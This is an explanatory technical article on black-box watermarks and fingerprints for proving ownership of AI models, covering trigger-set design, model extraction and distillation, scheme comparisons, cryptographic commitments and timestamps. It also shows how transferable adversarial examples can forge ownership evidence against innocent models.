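# Black-box watermarks for proving ownership of an AI model, and how adversarial inputs forge the evidence

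## What an ownership watermark has to prove

An ownership watermark is an unusual behaviour that the owner of an AI model deliberately trains into it so that they can recognise it later if someone else is using it. The owner chooses a set of secret inputs, assigns each an answer that an ordinary model would be unlikely to give, and trains the model to give those answers alongside its normal work. If a competitor then launches a suspiciously similar service, the owner can send it the secret inputs and count how many of the assigned answers come back, without looking inside the competitor's system. But anyone who knows how to craft misleading inputs can get such answers from an innocent model too, so the answers alone don't prove theft.

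### The owner, the thief and the judge

Training a strong model takes data, expertise and a great deal of computing power, but copying one takes hardly any of these. *Hashed Watermark as a Filter* (Yao, Song and Jin, 2026) puts the cost of training OpenAI's GPT-4 at around $40 million. *Don't Forget to Sign the Gradients!* (Aramoon, Chen and Qu, 2021) considers both a company that licensed a model for one product and quietly deploys it in another, and someone who gets hold of the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and sells them on the darknet. The paper assumes that the thief has skill and computing power but far less data than the owner. That seems right, since a thief with the owner's data could train their own model.

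The thief may serve customers an exact copy of the model, but Aramoon and colleagues think it safer to assume that the thief has altered it first. The usual alterations are fine-tuning (further training on other data), pruning (deleting weights that contribute little) and transfer learning (retraining the model for a related task). Model extraction works without access to the weights. The thief sends inputs to the owner's API, the interface through which customers use the model, collects the answers and trains a new model on them. In disputes over language models, people call this distillation, and Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of it in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026).

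A model made in any of these ways is a derived model. An independent model does the same task but was made without any use of the claimant's model, though its developer may have trained it on similar data.

The judge has to tell the two apart from outside. *iSeal* (2025), a scheme for language models, describes a thief who holds the weights and can inspect or change any of them, and a judge who has only black-box access and so can only send inputs and read outputs. A thief has obvious reasons not to give the judge access to the weights. An innocent suspect may also refuse, because that access can expose sensitive details of a model, as Bao, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Agentic Copyright Watermarking against Adversarial Evidence Forgery with Purification-Agnostic Curriculum Proxy Learning*.

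*False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses "accuser" for the party who claims that a model is stolen and "suspect" for the party who runs it, because "owner" and "thief" already assume the verdict. The judge in this literature is a neutral third party whom both sides trust, though the existence of such a party is still largely an assumption. *FIT-Print* (Shao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) includes such a verifier in its scheme but acknowledges that no mature legal provisions for one exist yet.

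### The trigger set

Researchers call the secret inputs and their assigned answers the trigger set. Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, built an early one for image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. They collected 100 abstract images and assigned each a class at random, so one got the label "automobile". Then they trained a classifier on these images and ordinary photographs together, so that it learned to recognise real cars and also to answer "automobile" for that one abstract image.

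On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, the marked classifier gave the assigned label for all 100 abstract images, while a classifier without the mark did so for 7. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the unmarked classifier did so for 1. Guessing would produce about the same low figures, which is why the method can work. On CIFAR-10, one guess in ten would match the assigned label, so a single match proves nothing, but guessing is very unlikely to match all 100.

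A model's match rate is the share of the trigger set on which it gives the assigned answers. The judge sets a decision threshold and finds that a model is derived from the owner's if its match rate is above that threshold. This test only makes sense if the assigned answers are wrong, or at least arbitrary. If Adi and colleagues had used photographs of cars with the label "automobile", any competent classifier would have had a high match rate, even if it had been trained independently.

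Other techniques go by similar names. Some watermarks are stored in the model's weights. Yao and colleagues, for instance, use a secret key to select certain weights and train a string of bits into them, and a verifier needs the weights to read the string. A fingerprint requires no training. The owner searches a finished model for inputs on which it already behaves distinctively and uses those as the trigger set. This doesn't reduce the model's accuracy, and it works for a model that has already leaked, when it is too late to train in a watermark.

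Watermarks in generated content serve a different purpose. In *Reject and Report* (2026), every image a generator produces carries a hidden signal that lets a verifier tell which model made it. A similar mark in text can show where the text came from, but *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) observes that this is a separate question from whether a suspect service runs on a derived model.

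### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, on purpose, so that a model gives a wrong answer. To a person the altered photograph of a cat still looks like the same cat. Finding one is an optimisation problem:

maximise L(f(x′), y) over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the original picture, y its true label and f the model. The loss L grows as the model's answer moves away from y. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the attacker allows. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) follows common practice and sets ε at 16/255, which lets every colour value move by at most 16 steps on a scale from 0 to 255, or about 6%.

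This version of the problem is untargeted, because any wrong answer will do. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a wrong answer t beforehand and minimises L(f(x′), t) within the same budget. Targeted attacks matter most for ownership evidence, since a trigger counts only if the model gives the label paired with it.

An attacker who has a model's weights can directly compute which small changes to a picture raise or lower the loss, but black-box access is often enough to fool a classifier. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, and some use only the labels the classifier returns.

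Sometimes the attacker needs no queries. Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an example made on one model also fools models its maker has never seen. Wang and colleagues altered 1,000 photographs using one network, ResNet-50, and tried them on others. A plain iterative method fooled ResNet-50 itself 99.6% of the time. It fooled VGG-16, a network of the same broad family, 36.5% of the time, and a vision transformer, which has a quite different design, 7.5% of the time. A stronger method called GRA raised the last two figures to 84.6% and 46.3%, though it fooled ResNet-50 slightly less often, at 97.5%. Transfer is far from certain, and it depends a good deal on the method and on how alike the two models are. One explanation NIST reports is that separately trained models learn overlapping decision boundaries, the borders between inputs that a model assigns to different classes.

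Those success rates are for untargeted attacks. Making an unseen model output a chosen label is harder, and Wang and colleagues allow 300 optimisation steps for it instead of 10. But a dishonest accuser, unlike an ordinary attacker, writes the trigger set, including its labels, and can choose whichever wrong label is easiest to produce.

A judge can't treat every adversarial example in the evidence as a sign of fraud, because honest owners use them too. Shao and colleagues describe a family of fingerprints that consist of adversarial examples. These inputs lie close to a model's decision boundary, and the owner hopes that a copy will make the same mistakes on them while an independent model will not. The fingerprint is good if the examples transfer to derived models but not to independent ones. If they transfer to independent models too, the test will falsely implicate the owners of those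 models.

### What the mark has to satisfy

Adi and colleagues state the requirements as formal security definitions, and Aramoon and colleagues list much the same ones in plainer terms. Four of these requirements matter in an ownership dispute.

A watermarked model has to stay accurate, or no owner would use the watermark. This requirement is easier to meet than the others. The marked CIFAR-10 classifier of Adi and colleagues got 93.81% of ordinary test pictures right, against 93.42% without the mark. On CIFAR-100, the marked classifier was about a third of a percentage point less accurate than the unmarked one.

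The watermark also has to survive a thief's changes to the model. No watermark can survive every change, so a sensible requirement is that removing it should either destroy most of the model's performance or take about as much effort as honest training. Setting all the weights to zero doesn't count as a successful removal because it destroys the model, and training a new model from scratch doesn't count because it makes the theft pointless.

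Nobody but the owner should be able to claim the model. The most obvious rival is the thief, who may answer an accusation by claiming ownership and presenting a second watermark. Yao and colleagues argue that a second mark alone does not help the thief as long as the first remains, because only the owner can produce a version of the model that contains just their own mark. This argument fails if the rival can find a "mark" in the model without adding anything, which adversarial examples make possible. Bao and colleagues point out that this kind of forgery leaves the model unchanged, so its performance does not suffer and there is no tampering to discover.

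Finally, independent models must not match the watermark, either by coincidence or because an accuser has built a trigger set that many models will match.

Aramoon and colleagues add that the mark should take few resources to check and be able to hold a long signature. Both properties are convenient, but an ownership claim can succeed without them.

The second and fourth requirements conflict most sharply when a thief extracts a model. The extracted model contains none of the owner's weights, and the thief chose its architecture and gathered its training inputs. An independent model for the same task might differ from it only in where the answers in its training data came from. The watermark has to carry over from the owner's model to the extracted one without appearing in the independent one.

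### Two ways to decide wrongly

A judge can wrongly clear a thief or condemn an innocent party. The first mistake leaves the owner without a remedy. The second may subject the innocent party to a baseless intellectual-property claim, needless legal or compliance procedures, and damage to reputation and operations, according to *LiteGuard* (2026), a fingerprinting method. Raising the decision threshold makes the second mistake rarer and the first more common. *LiteGuard* therefore treats a match as grounds for further investigation, with new queries and other kinds of evidence, and leaves the verdict to a later stage. *Robust GNN Watermarking via Implicit Perception of Topological Invariants* (2025) also cautions that passing the test does not by itself establish copying or legal title, and that failing it does not show that the accuser has no rights in the model.

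Moving the threshold is a reasonable way to guard against coincidental matches but a poor way to guard against fraud. Bao and colleagues forged triggers that matched an existing model as well as its genuine watermark did, and when that happens no threshold can separate the real evidence from the fake.

For years, researchers worried mainly about people who steal models. Liu and colleagues surveyed eleven watermarking schemes and five fingerprinting schemes, and concluded that most work in the field put robustness against a malicious suspect first. Shao and colleagues found the same imbalance in fingerprinting research. This happened because the field set out to protect companies that sell models, and so treated the accuser as the victim.

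Adi and colleagues are a partial exception. They criticised earlier schemes for not dealing explicitly with fraudulent claims, and they required that nobody be able to prepare a claim that would succeed against a model they had never seen. But they argue that their scheme meets this requirement by assuming that a cheat can only rely on luck, because a model labels meaningless pictures at random and gets nearly all ordinary pictures right, whichever ones the cheat selects. A model that labels 94% of ordinary photographs correctly can still mislabel almost every photograph that somebody has altered to fool it.

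## Choosing the trigger inputs and training them into the model

An owner embeds a watermark by ordinary training. The triggers and their assigned labels form a second, much smaller set of training data, and the model learns both sets at once. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Black-Box Model Ownership Verification through Information Theory*, write the usual objective as

minimise E_D[L(f(x), y)] + λ · E_T[L(f(t), a)]

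The first term is the average loss on ordinary pictures x with true labels y. The second is the average loss on triggers t with assigned labels a, and λ sets how much weight the triggers get. Most schemes use some version of this loss and differ mainly in their choice of t and a. That choice largely determines how much accuracy the model loses and whether a copy made through the API also carries the watermark.

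### Mixing the triggers into ordinary training

Adi and colleagues trained their 100 randomly labelled abstract images into ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network. They trained the network on small batches of data, adding two triggers to each batch of 100 photographs. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training photographs, so one pass through them takes 500 batches and includes each trigger about ten times. Over the full 60 passes, the network trains on each photograph 60 times and each trigger about 600 times. The repetition is needed because no rule connects an abstract image with its random label, so the network has to memorise each pair. Adi and colleagues also tried four and eight triggers per batch, but two worked best.

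The owner can include the triggers from the start of training or take a finished model and train it further with the triggers mixed in. The CIFAR-10 figures given earlier are for a model watermarked from scratch. The model watermarked after training also gave every trigger its assigned label and was almost as accurate, at 93.65%. Watermarking a finished model is quicker, but the watermark faded more when Adi and colleagues fine-tuned the models, so training from scratch is better if the owner has the resources.

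The method also worked on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. The marked model got 66.51% of test pictures right, compared with 66.64% for the unmarked model. The match rate was 100% for the marked model and 0% for the unmarked one.

Another advantage of random images with random labels is that the pairs are unrelated to each other, so an owner can reveal some in one dispute without revealing anything about the rest.

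### Patterns, and why copies forget them

A pattern gives the model something simpler to learn. The owner stamps the same mark on many ordinary photographs and assigns them all to one target class. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable Model Watermarking*, describe the stamping, pixel by pixel, as

t = x · (1 − m) + δ · m

where x is the photograph, δ the pattern and m a mask that is 1 where the pattern covers the photograph and 0 elsewhere. The pattern could be a logo or the word "TEST". The network now has one rule to learn instead of a hundred exceptions, and the owner can make new triggers at any time by stamping more photographs. The drawback is that anyone who sees one trigger can work out the others.

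Abstract images and patterns both work poorly as triggers against model extraction. The thief trains the copy on the API's answers to ordinary photographs, so the copy never learns how to respond to the triggers. In *DeepTracer*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that in a network marked with abstract images, the triggers activated different neurons from ordinary pictures. A large network has enough capacity to handle triggers and ordinary pictures separately, so a copy can learn to classify ordinary pictures without the neurons used for the triggers.

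Hu and colleagues prove a version of this for triggers that don't overlap with ordinary inputs. In that case, some internal representation is always as good as possible for the ordinary task and contains no information about the watermark. So a copy can lose the mark without getting worse at the ordinary task, although the proof doesn't show that any particular copy will.

Many extracted copies escaped detection in experiments by Hu and colleagues. They set the decision threshold so that the test would wrongly flag 5% of unmarked models, then ran it on 20 extracted copies. On CIFAR-10, the test caught 20% of the copies of models marked with abstract images and 10% of the copies of models marked with logos. The rates on CIFAR-100 were higher, at 65% and 20%, but still too low for an owner to rely on.

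### Tying the mark to the ordinary task

If copies forget the mark because the network stores it separately, the obvious remedy is to stop the network from doing so. *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction* (2020), usually shortened to EWE, does this with an extra term in the training objective, the soft nearest neighbour loss:

SNNL = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ Σ_{j≠i, yⱼ=yᵢ} exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/T) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖²/T) ]

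Each x is the network's internal representation of one of N pictures, and y labels that picture as a trigger or an ordinary one. T controls how quickly a neighbour's influence fades with distance. The fraction inside the logarithm is roughly the share of a picture's close neighbours that belong to its own group. If the triggers form their own cluster, this share is near 1 and the loss is near 0, but as triggers and ordinary pictures mix, the share falls and the loss rises. EWE trains the network to keep the loss high, so that the same neurons handle both groups and a thief who copies the ordinary behaviour also copies the watermark.

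EWE's results vary between studies. Hu and colleagues detected 80% of the extracted copies on CIFAR-10 and all of them on CIFAR-100, but only 35% on Caltech-101, a collection of larger photographs. EWE also lowered the marked models' accuracy by 3.1, 6.4 and 14.2 percentage points on the three collections, respectively. Zhu and colleagues instead measured the copies' match rate, which averaged 41% on CIFAR-10, with large differences between runs, and 16% on CIFAR-100. In the tests for *DeepTracer*, the marked CIFAR-10 model matched only 19% of its own triggers, while one copy of it matched 80%. A copy should not carry more of the mark than the original, so training probably failed to embed the mark properly in that test.

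The owner can also tie the mark to the task by building triggers from ordinary pictures. MEA-Defender (2024) joins pictures from two classes into one trigger, and DeepTracer (November 2025) joins pictures from four. To choose DeepTracer's four classes, the owner averages the network's internal features for each class, groups the classes into four clusters, and picks the class nearest the centre of each cluster, so that together the four cover much of what the model has learned. Each trigger is a collage of one shrunken picture from each of these classes, labelled with the class to which an unmarked model gives the lowest probability for such collages. During training, an extra loss moves the features of every example towards the centre of its labelled class and away from the other centres, so the collages' features become similar to those of genuine members of the target class.

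The owner then simulates a theft by extracting a copy of their own model. They keep only the collages that get the assigned label from both the marked model and the copy but not from an unmarked model. From these they take the 2,000 on which the copy is most confident. On CIFAR-10, a stolen copy's match rate was 82% with the collages alone, 95% when the extra loss was added and 99% when the selection was added as well.

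The marked CIFAR-10 model was as accurate as an unmarked one (85.59% against 85.31%), and on CIFAR-100 it lost about one percentage point. To test extraction, Yang and colleagues copied the model with Knockoff, which queries the victim model with public images. The CIFAR-10 copy matched 98.75% of the triggers when the API returned probabilities for all classes, and 74.70% when it returned only the winning label.

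The share of triggers a stolen copy matches also depends on the network the thief chooses. In a separate test with CIFAR-10 pictures as queries, a copy with the victim's own architecture matched 83% of the triggers, while a much deeper network, DenseNet-161, matched 42%. DeepTracer declares a model stolen at 20%, so the DenseNet copy is still well above the threshold, but it can lose far fewer matches to later tampering before it falls below.

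### Hiding the trigger in the whole picture

A person who looks at DeepTracer's collages will see at once that they are odd, and so could a thief who screens incoming queries. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *ComMark*, try to keep the mark robust while making it invisible. Their December 2025 scheme uses compression as the trigger. The owner cuts a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, converts each block into frequencies and rounds the strength F of each frequency to a multiple of a preset step Q:

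F′ = round(F / Q) · Q

Rounding sets weak high frequencies, which hold the finest detail, to zero. The picture that is converted back looks the same to a person but lacks that detail everywhere. These are the core steps of JPEG compression, which is used here at a quality setting of 90 out of 100.

The owner treats 10% of the training pictures this way and assigns them all to one target class. Each pass through the data also includes cropped, blurred, noisy and otherwise distorted versions of half the pictures, with their labels unchanged. These teach the model to recognise a trigger after someone has tampered with it, and not to mistake an ordinary blurred picture for a trigger. A further loss draws pictures with the same label together, much as in DeepTracer.

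On CIFAR-10, the marked model had a match rate of 100% and an accuracy of 88.12%, compared with 89.79% for an unmarked model. The triggers scored 0.998 on SSIM, a similarity measure where 1 means identical to the original picture. Images with stamped text scored 0.990 even though anyone can read the text, so SSIM is a poor guide to what a person would notice. A copy of the CIFAR-10 model stolen with Knockoff had 72% accuracy and matched 99% of the triggers.

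Other extraction results for ComMark are less convincing than they look. On a set of traffic signs, one copy matched 100% of the triggers but recognised fewer than 5% of the signs. All the triggers carry the same label, so a broken model that gives this label to every picture would also match 100% of them. For ComMark, DeepTracer and any other scheme with a single target class, a high match rate is therefore weak evidence that a copy inherited the watermark, unless the copy also classifies ordinary inputs accurately.

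Compression is also an unusually common operation to use as a secret. The marked CIFAR-10 model gave the target label to 19% of pictures compressed in another format, WebP, and to about 15% of those in JPEG 2000, compared with about 10% expected by chance. Ordinary JPEG files go through the same steps as the triggers, so a customer's photograph saved at a similar quality could plausibly set off the watermark. Anyone who guesses that the secret is compression can make their own triggers.

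### Triggers with the right answer

All the triggers described so far make the model learn something false. Zhu and colleagues argue that this does more damage than test accuracy shows, because each memorised mistake leaves a shortcut that an attacker can find. They searched for a single fixed change of at most 200 pixels, less than 0.5% of the picture, that would make a classifier misclassify as many pictures as possible. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the best such change made an unmarked model misclassify 2.4% of pictures, compared with 83% for models marked with EWE and 67% for models marked with MEA-Defender.

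Researchers also built a deliberately crude watermark to show how easy it is to do well on the usual tests. They took unaltered pictures from one class, labelled them as another and trained the model on them after every batch. On CIFAR-100, this watermark survived extraction better than the published schemes they compared it with. In the extreme case, the model mislabels the whole source class, and an extracted copy learns the same mistake from the answers to ordinary queries. Overall accuracy falls by only about one percentage point because each class makes up 1% of the test set, so an owner should check a marked model's accuracy class by class.

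The alternative is to choose inputs that most models get wrong and teach the marked model to get them right. An independent model then fails the test by being ordinary. Le Merrer, Pérez and Trédan (2017), in *Adversarial Frontier Stitching for Remote Neural Network Watermarking*, were early with this idea. They start from a trained classifier and make adversarial examples in a single step:

x* = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

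The gradient ∇ₓJ shows how the model's loss J changes with each pixel, and the method moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises J. Half of the trigger set consists of altered pictures that the model misclassifies, and the other half of altered pictures that it still labels correctly but that now lie near its decision boundary. The owner fine-tunes the model until it labels the whole set correctly. Training on the first half moves the boundary outwards around each trigger, and the second half keeps it from moving further than necessary.

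Le Merrer and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with three small networks. The simplest network lost 0.4 percentage points of accuracy on average with 20 triggers and 0.8 with 100, while a recurrent network lost almost nothing. With small perturbations (ε of 0.025 or 0.1), some unmarked networks also labelled enough triggers correctly to look stolen. These false matches disappeared completely only at an ε of 0.5, which changes the image enough to be easily visible.

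Adi and colleagues objected that the method depends heavily on adversarial examples transferring between models, and that nobody knew exactly when they do. The method might also implicate innocent developers, because many train their models to resist adversarial examples, and such a model might label the triggers correctly without being copied from the accuser's. Le Merrer and colleagues also assumed that the thief has an exact copy of the model's weights, and left extraction to future work.

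Zhu and colleagues took up the idea with better triggers, which they make with a diffusion model, a generator that turns random noise into a picture step by step. They use it to generate a picture of a particular class, steering it towards pictures that an ordinary classifier gets wrong. They can adjust the starting noise, which affects shape and composition, then each denoising step, and finally the fine detail of the finished picture. The result is an unrestricted adversarial example. No perturbation budget applies, because the picture is generated from noise rather than made by slightly altering an existing photograph, but a person can still tell what it shows.

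The owner trains the model to label these pictures correctly and also tries to make the model easy to imitate, because the more closely a thief's copy imitates it, the more of the watermark the copy inherits. Training rewards the model for giving similar answers when a random patch of the picture is missing, and the API returns less confident probabilities, which contain more information about how the classes relate.

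On CIFAR-10, extracted copies matched 88% of these triggers, about the same as for MEA-Defender, but the marked model's accuracy was 94.0%, compared with 85.0% for MEA-Defender's. On Imagenette, the copies matched 68%. To avoid accusing innocent models that are good at hard pictures, Zhu and colleagues take the share of triggers a suspect model matches and subtract its accuracy on a second group of generated pictures, which still fool the marked model. For unmarked models, this difference was within about one percentage point of zero. The pixel attack described above fooled their marked model on 2.5% of pictures, almost the same as for the unmarked one.

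### Altering the answers instead of the model

An owner who mainly fears extraction can leave the model unchanged. In *DAWN* (2019), the API gives a wrong answer to a small share of each customer's queries. The owner records these queries and answers as the trigger set. A thief who trains a copy on the API's answers also trains the watermark into it.

The API has to select the same pictures for wrong answers every time, because a customer who sends the same picture twice and gets two different answers will notice. It can do this with a keyed function, which combines the picture with a secret key and returns a number. The same picture always produces the same number, but the number looks random to anyone without the key. If it falls below a set limit, the API gives a wrong answer, and other digits of the number can determine which wrong label it gives. The thief therefore can't predict which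 answers are false. The owner can recompute them later using the key.

*A survey of deep neural network watermarking techniques* (2021) reports that copies of a nine-layer CIFAR-10 network matched 92% to 93% of the altered answers and classified 78% to 79% of ordinary test pictures correctly. Against another extraction method, PRADA, the match rate was 98% on traffic signs and 100% on MNIST. On MNIST, the altered answers also lowered the copy's accuracy from 95% to 79%.

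This mark survives model extraction more reliably than most because the thief trains the copy on the triggers. Honest customers also get wrong answers, though. That may be tolerable in a photo app but not in a medical service, however few the errors. The mark also exists only in the API's answers, so someone who steals the weights gets a model without it.

### How much a single label can carry

Hu and colleagues think that schemes which read only the winning label face a deeper limit. A label chosen from C classes can carry at most log C of information, or about 3.3 bits for ten classes. If Ŷ is the model's answer, Y the true class and W the assigned label, then

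I(Ŷ; Y) + I(Ŷ; W | Y) ≤ log C

The first term is the information the answer gives about the true class. The second is the information it adds about the watermark once the true class is known. A very accurate classifier uses almost all the available information for the first term, so almost none is left for the second. Hu and colleagues call this a capacity crisis.

They tested it with 250 rotated training pictures from one CIFAR-10 class. When all the pictures had the same wrong label, the model's accuracy fell from 93.8% to 82.5%, roughly what it would lose by misreading that entire class. The match rate fell from 95% to 47% after extraction. With random labels, accuracy fell by only 2.3 percentage points, but the match rate fell from 92% to 13% after extraction.

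The inequality is sound, but "crisis" overstates what it proves. It applies only to inputs on which the model must both name the true class and show an unrelated mark. An owner can train the model to mislabel a few hundred secret pictures, as Adi and colleagues did, with little effect on ordinary accuracy. The main difficulty is getting a copy to learn those exceptions from ordinary queries. The inequality also assumes that the assigned label is unrelated to the true class, but Zhu and colleagues label their generated triggers with the true class. Even in Hu and colleagues' own comparison, the mark from a 2026 label-based scheme called CFW survived in every extracted copy, and accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10, though it fell by 4.4 on Caltech-101. There does seem to be a trade-off between accuracy and the mark's survival, but it is much smaller in some designs than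 in others.

Their own scheme, TOPMark, avoids the trade-off by using more of the output. Many APIs return the k most likely classes with their probabilities. TOPMark sets aside the model's main prediction and divides the remaining classes into two secret groups, using a hash of the owner's identity, the model's identity and a key. Each trigger is a rotated training picture with an assigned bit. Training shifts probability towards the first group if the bit is 0 and towards the second if it is 1, while keeping the main prediction correct. The judge recovers the bit by checking which group has the higher average probability. An unmarked model gets about half the bits right by chance, so a single trigger is weaker evidence than in a ten-class scheme.

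The marked models lost at most 0.1 percentage points of accuracy on three image datasets, and the test detected every copy made by distillation. Using only the three most likely classes gave nearly the full effect. When the thief trained only on the most likely label for each input, the test still detected every copy on CIFAR-10 but only 55% on CIFAR-100, where the copies were also much less accurate.

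TOPMark's weakness is that the judge needs probabilities from an API the suspect runs. Many services do publish probabilities, as Hu and colleagues say, but a thief who has heard of the method can return only a label. Unless a judge can order the suspect to disclose probabilities, an owner would be unwise to rely on this mark alone.

### The families side by side

The extraction figures below use two measures. "Copies caught" is the share of extracted models that the test flags when it also wrongly flags 5% of unmarked models, and "triggers matched" is the match rate of the extracted models. Accuracy losses are in percentage points, and all figures are for CIFAR-10 unless the table names another dataset. The studies used different networks and attacks, so small differences between rows mean little.

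| Family | Access needed | Cost in accuracy | Survival under extraction | How natural the triggers look | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract images, random labels | Training; suspect's labels | 0.5 | 20% of copies caught | Plainly out of place | Hu and colleagues |
| Stamped logo or text | Training; suspect's labels | 0.4 | 10% of copies caught | Ordinary photograph with a visible mark | Hu and colleagues |
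| Entangled features (EWE) | Training; suspect's labels | 3.1 | 80% of copies caught | Picture with an added pattern | Hu and colleagues |
| Collage of four classes (DeepTracer) | Training; suspect's labels | None | 75–100% of triggers matched | Real pictures in an odd arrangement | Yang and colleagues |
| Compressed pictures (ComMark) | Training; suspect's labels | 1.7 | 85–99% of triggers matched | Almost identical to the originals | Yang and colleagues |
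| Adversarial examples, correct labels (frontier stitching) | Fine-tuning; suspect's labels | Up to 0.8 on average (MNIST) | Not tested | Digits with visible noise | Le Merrer and colleagues |
| Generated adversarial examples, correct labels | Training; suspect's labels | 0.3 (Imagenette) | 88% of triggers matched | Realistic pictures | Zhu and colleagues |
| Altered API answers (DAWN) | Control of the API; suspect's labels | The share of answers altered | 92–93% of triggers matched | The thief's own queries | *A survey of deep neural network watermarking techniques* |
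| Top-k probabilities (TOPMark) | Training; suspect's probabilities | None | 100% of copies caught | Rotated photographs | Hu and colleagues |

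## Binding the evidence to its owner before a dispute

A trigger set that matches a model could come from an owner who trained the model on it or from a forger who searched for it once the model was finished. Kallas and Furon (2022) argue in *ROSE* that the judge should assume by default that the accuser is a usurper who found the evidence after the model was trained.

An honest owner can overcome that suspicion by registering the evidence before releasing the model, so that the date shows which came first. Another way is to compute the labels from the pictures by a fixed rule, which stops a forger from choosing both the pictures and the labels to suit an existing model.

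### Commitments

An owner who registered the triggers by publishing them would give them away to every thief. A commitment solves this problem. Adi and colleagues compare it to locking a secret in a vault and handing the vault to someone else. To commit to a secret x, the owner picks a random string r and publishes

c = Com(x, r)

To open the commitment later, the owner reveals x and r, and anyone can check that they produce c. A good scheme is hiding, meaning c reveals nothing about x, and binding, meaning the owner can't find a different secret that opens the same c.

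The usual tool is a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256. It turns a file of any size into a short string, and changing one bit of the file changes the string unpredictably. Nobody knows a practical way to find a file that produces a given string. The owner can therefore publish the hash of x and r together. The random string r matters most when x is a label, because without r anyone could hash all ten possible labels and see which one matches the published hash.

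### Generating keys, marking and verifying

Adi and colleagues build their scheme from three algorithms.

KeyGen draws a trigger set of n pictures with wrong labels and commits to each picture and each label separately, using 2n random strings. The pictures, labels and random strings form the secret marking key, mk. The 2n commitments form the public verification key, vk.

Mark takes a model M and the secret key, trains the triggers into the model and returns the marked model M̂.

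Verify takes both keys and the suspect's model. The judge checks that every assigned label is wrong, that every commitment opens correctly, and that the model gives the assigned label for all but a small fraction ε of the triggers. Software can open the commitments and count the matches, but a person has to confirm that the labels are wrong.

### The security games

Cryptographers often define security as a game that a cheat tries to win. The scheme is secure if every cheat with realistic computing power has only a negligible chance of winning, one that shrinks extremely fast as n grows. Below, A is the cheat, and in an "honest run" an honest owner generates keys and trains a marked model.

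Non-trivial ownership means that nobody can prepare a claim in advance that will succeed against a model they have never seen:

1. (mk′, vk′) ← A()
2. (M̂, mk, vk) ← honest run
3. A wins if Verify(mk′, vk′, M̂) = 1

Unforgeability means that nobody can use the owner's public key to claim the model without knowing the secret key:

1. (M̂, mk, vk) ← honest run
2. (M′, mk′) ← A(M̂, vk)
3. A wins if Verify(mk′, vk, M′) = 1

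Unremovability means that nobody can get rid of the mark and keep a good model:

1. (M̂, mk, vk) ← honest run
2. M′ ← A(M̂, vk)
3. A wins if M′ is about as accurate as M̂ and Verify(mk, vk, M′) = 0

Adi and colleagues prove that their scheme is secure in all three games if the commitments are hiding and binding, the number of possible inputs is enormous, and the training method creates a "strong backdoor". A backdoor is strong if two randomly drawn trigger sets almost never overlap, and if anyone who can quickly remove the mark from a good model could, in the same time, turn any model into a good one.

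The argument for unforgeability is that the cheat can win only by opening the owner's commitments. The commitments don't reveal what the owner put in them, so the cheat would almost certainly have to open them to something else, which the commitments' binding property prevents.

The proof of unremovability replaces the owner's commitments one at a time with commitments to unrelated triggers. The cheat can't tell the difference, so the public key doesn't help them remove the mark. If they can still remove it, the backdoor was not strong. The theorem therefore assumes most of what an owner would want to know about removal, and only experiments can show whether a real network's backdoor is strong.

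The argument for non-trivial ownership is the weakest. Binding prevents a cheat from changing the triggers after seeing the model. The rest of the argument depends on the assumption that a cheat can then succeed only by luck, which is false because of transferable adversarial examples.

The proof requires a model to label meaningless pictures at random, which is also doubtful. In *ChainMarks*, Choi, Wang and colleagues (2025) fed ten million random inputs to a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The model put 99.6% of them in a single class and never used five of the ten classes. A cheat could therefore commit to 100 pictures of noise and label them all "bird". If other models favour one class as strongly, and each class is equally likely to be the favoured one, this claim would succeed against about one model in ten. That chance does not shrink as the cheat's trigger set grows. Adi and colleagues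 chose their labels at random, but Verify checks only that the labels are wrong.

### Why the public key needs a date

None of the three games covers the simplest fraud, in which a forger studies a finished model and then makes both keys, using targeted adversarial examples for all the triggers. The non-trivial ownership game requires the forger to make the keys before the model exists, while the unforgeability game lets the forger see the model but requires them to use the owner's public key. Adi and colleagues argued that random images and labels make such attacks "extremely hard", but Kallas and Furon object that no experiment supports this.

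The protection comes instead from a remark about implementation, where Adi and colleagues require the owner to publish the verification key before anyone uses Verify, for instance on a blockchain or another timestamped bulletin board. Taken literally, this requirement is too weak, because a forger could examine a competitor's model, publish a key and then bring a claim. The key has to be older than the suspect's model, and a careful owner will publish it before releasing their own model, since a thief can start forging as soon as they have a copy.

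Liu and colleagues set out a stricter version, in which a single time-stamped commitment covers the accuser's identity, the accuser's model, the trigger inputs and their labels. The judge checks that both the accuser's model and the suspect's model respond to the triggers, that the commitment opens, and that it is older than any commitment the suspect has made. Without the identity, anyone who can open the commitment could claim it, including a bystander who learned the secret when the owner revealed it in an earlier dispute. *Solving the Capsulation Attack against Backdoor-based Deep Neural Network Watermarks* (2022) also includes an identity key in the evidence, along with a hash of the triggers.

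In *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers* (2026), which concerns classifiers that represent data as very long vectors, the owner generates the whole trigger set from one secret key. The owner can therefore fix every trigger and label by time-stamping a single hash of that key, instead of making hundreds of commitments. However, revealing the key to open the commitment also reveals every trigger and label at once.

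Few owners seem to take this precaution. Liu and colleagues found that most published schemes don't explicitly call for a time-stamp and that some don't mention commitments at all. They knew of no existing model that had a time-stamp. Even developers who never expect to sue anyone have a good reason to time-stamp each model before release. If they are wrongly accused and have no dated commitment, the judge has no certified date to compare with the accuser's and must rely on release notes, server logs or witnesses.

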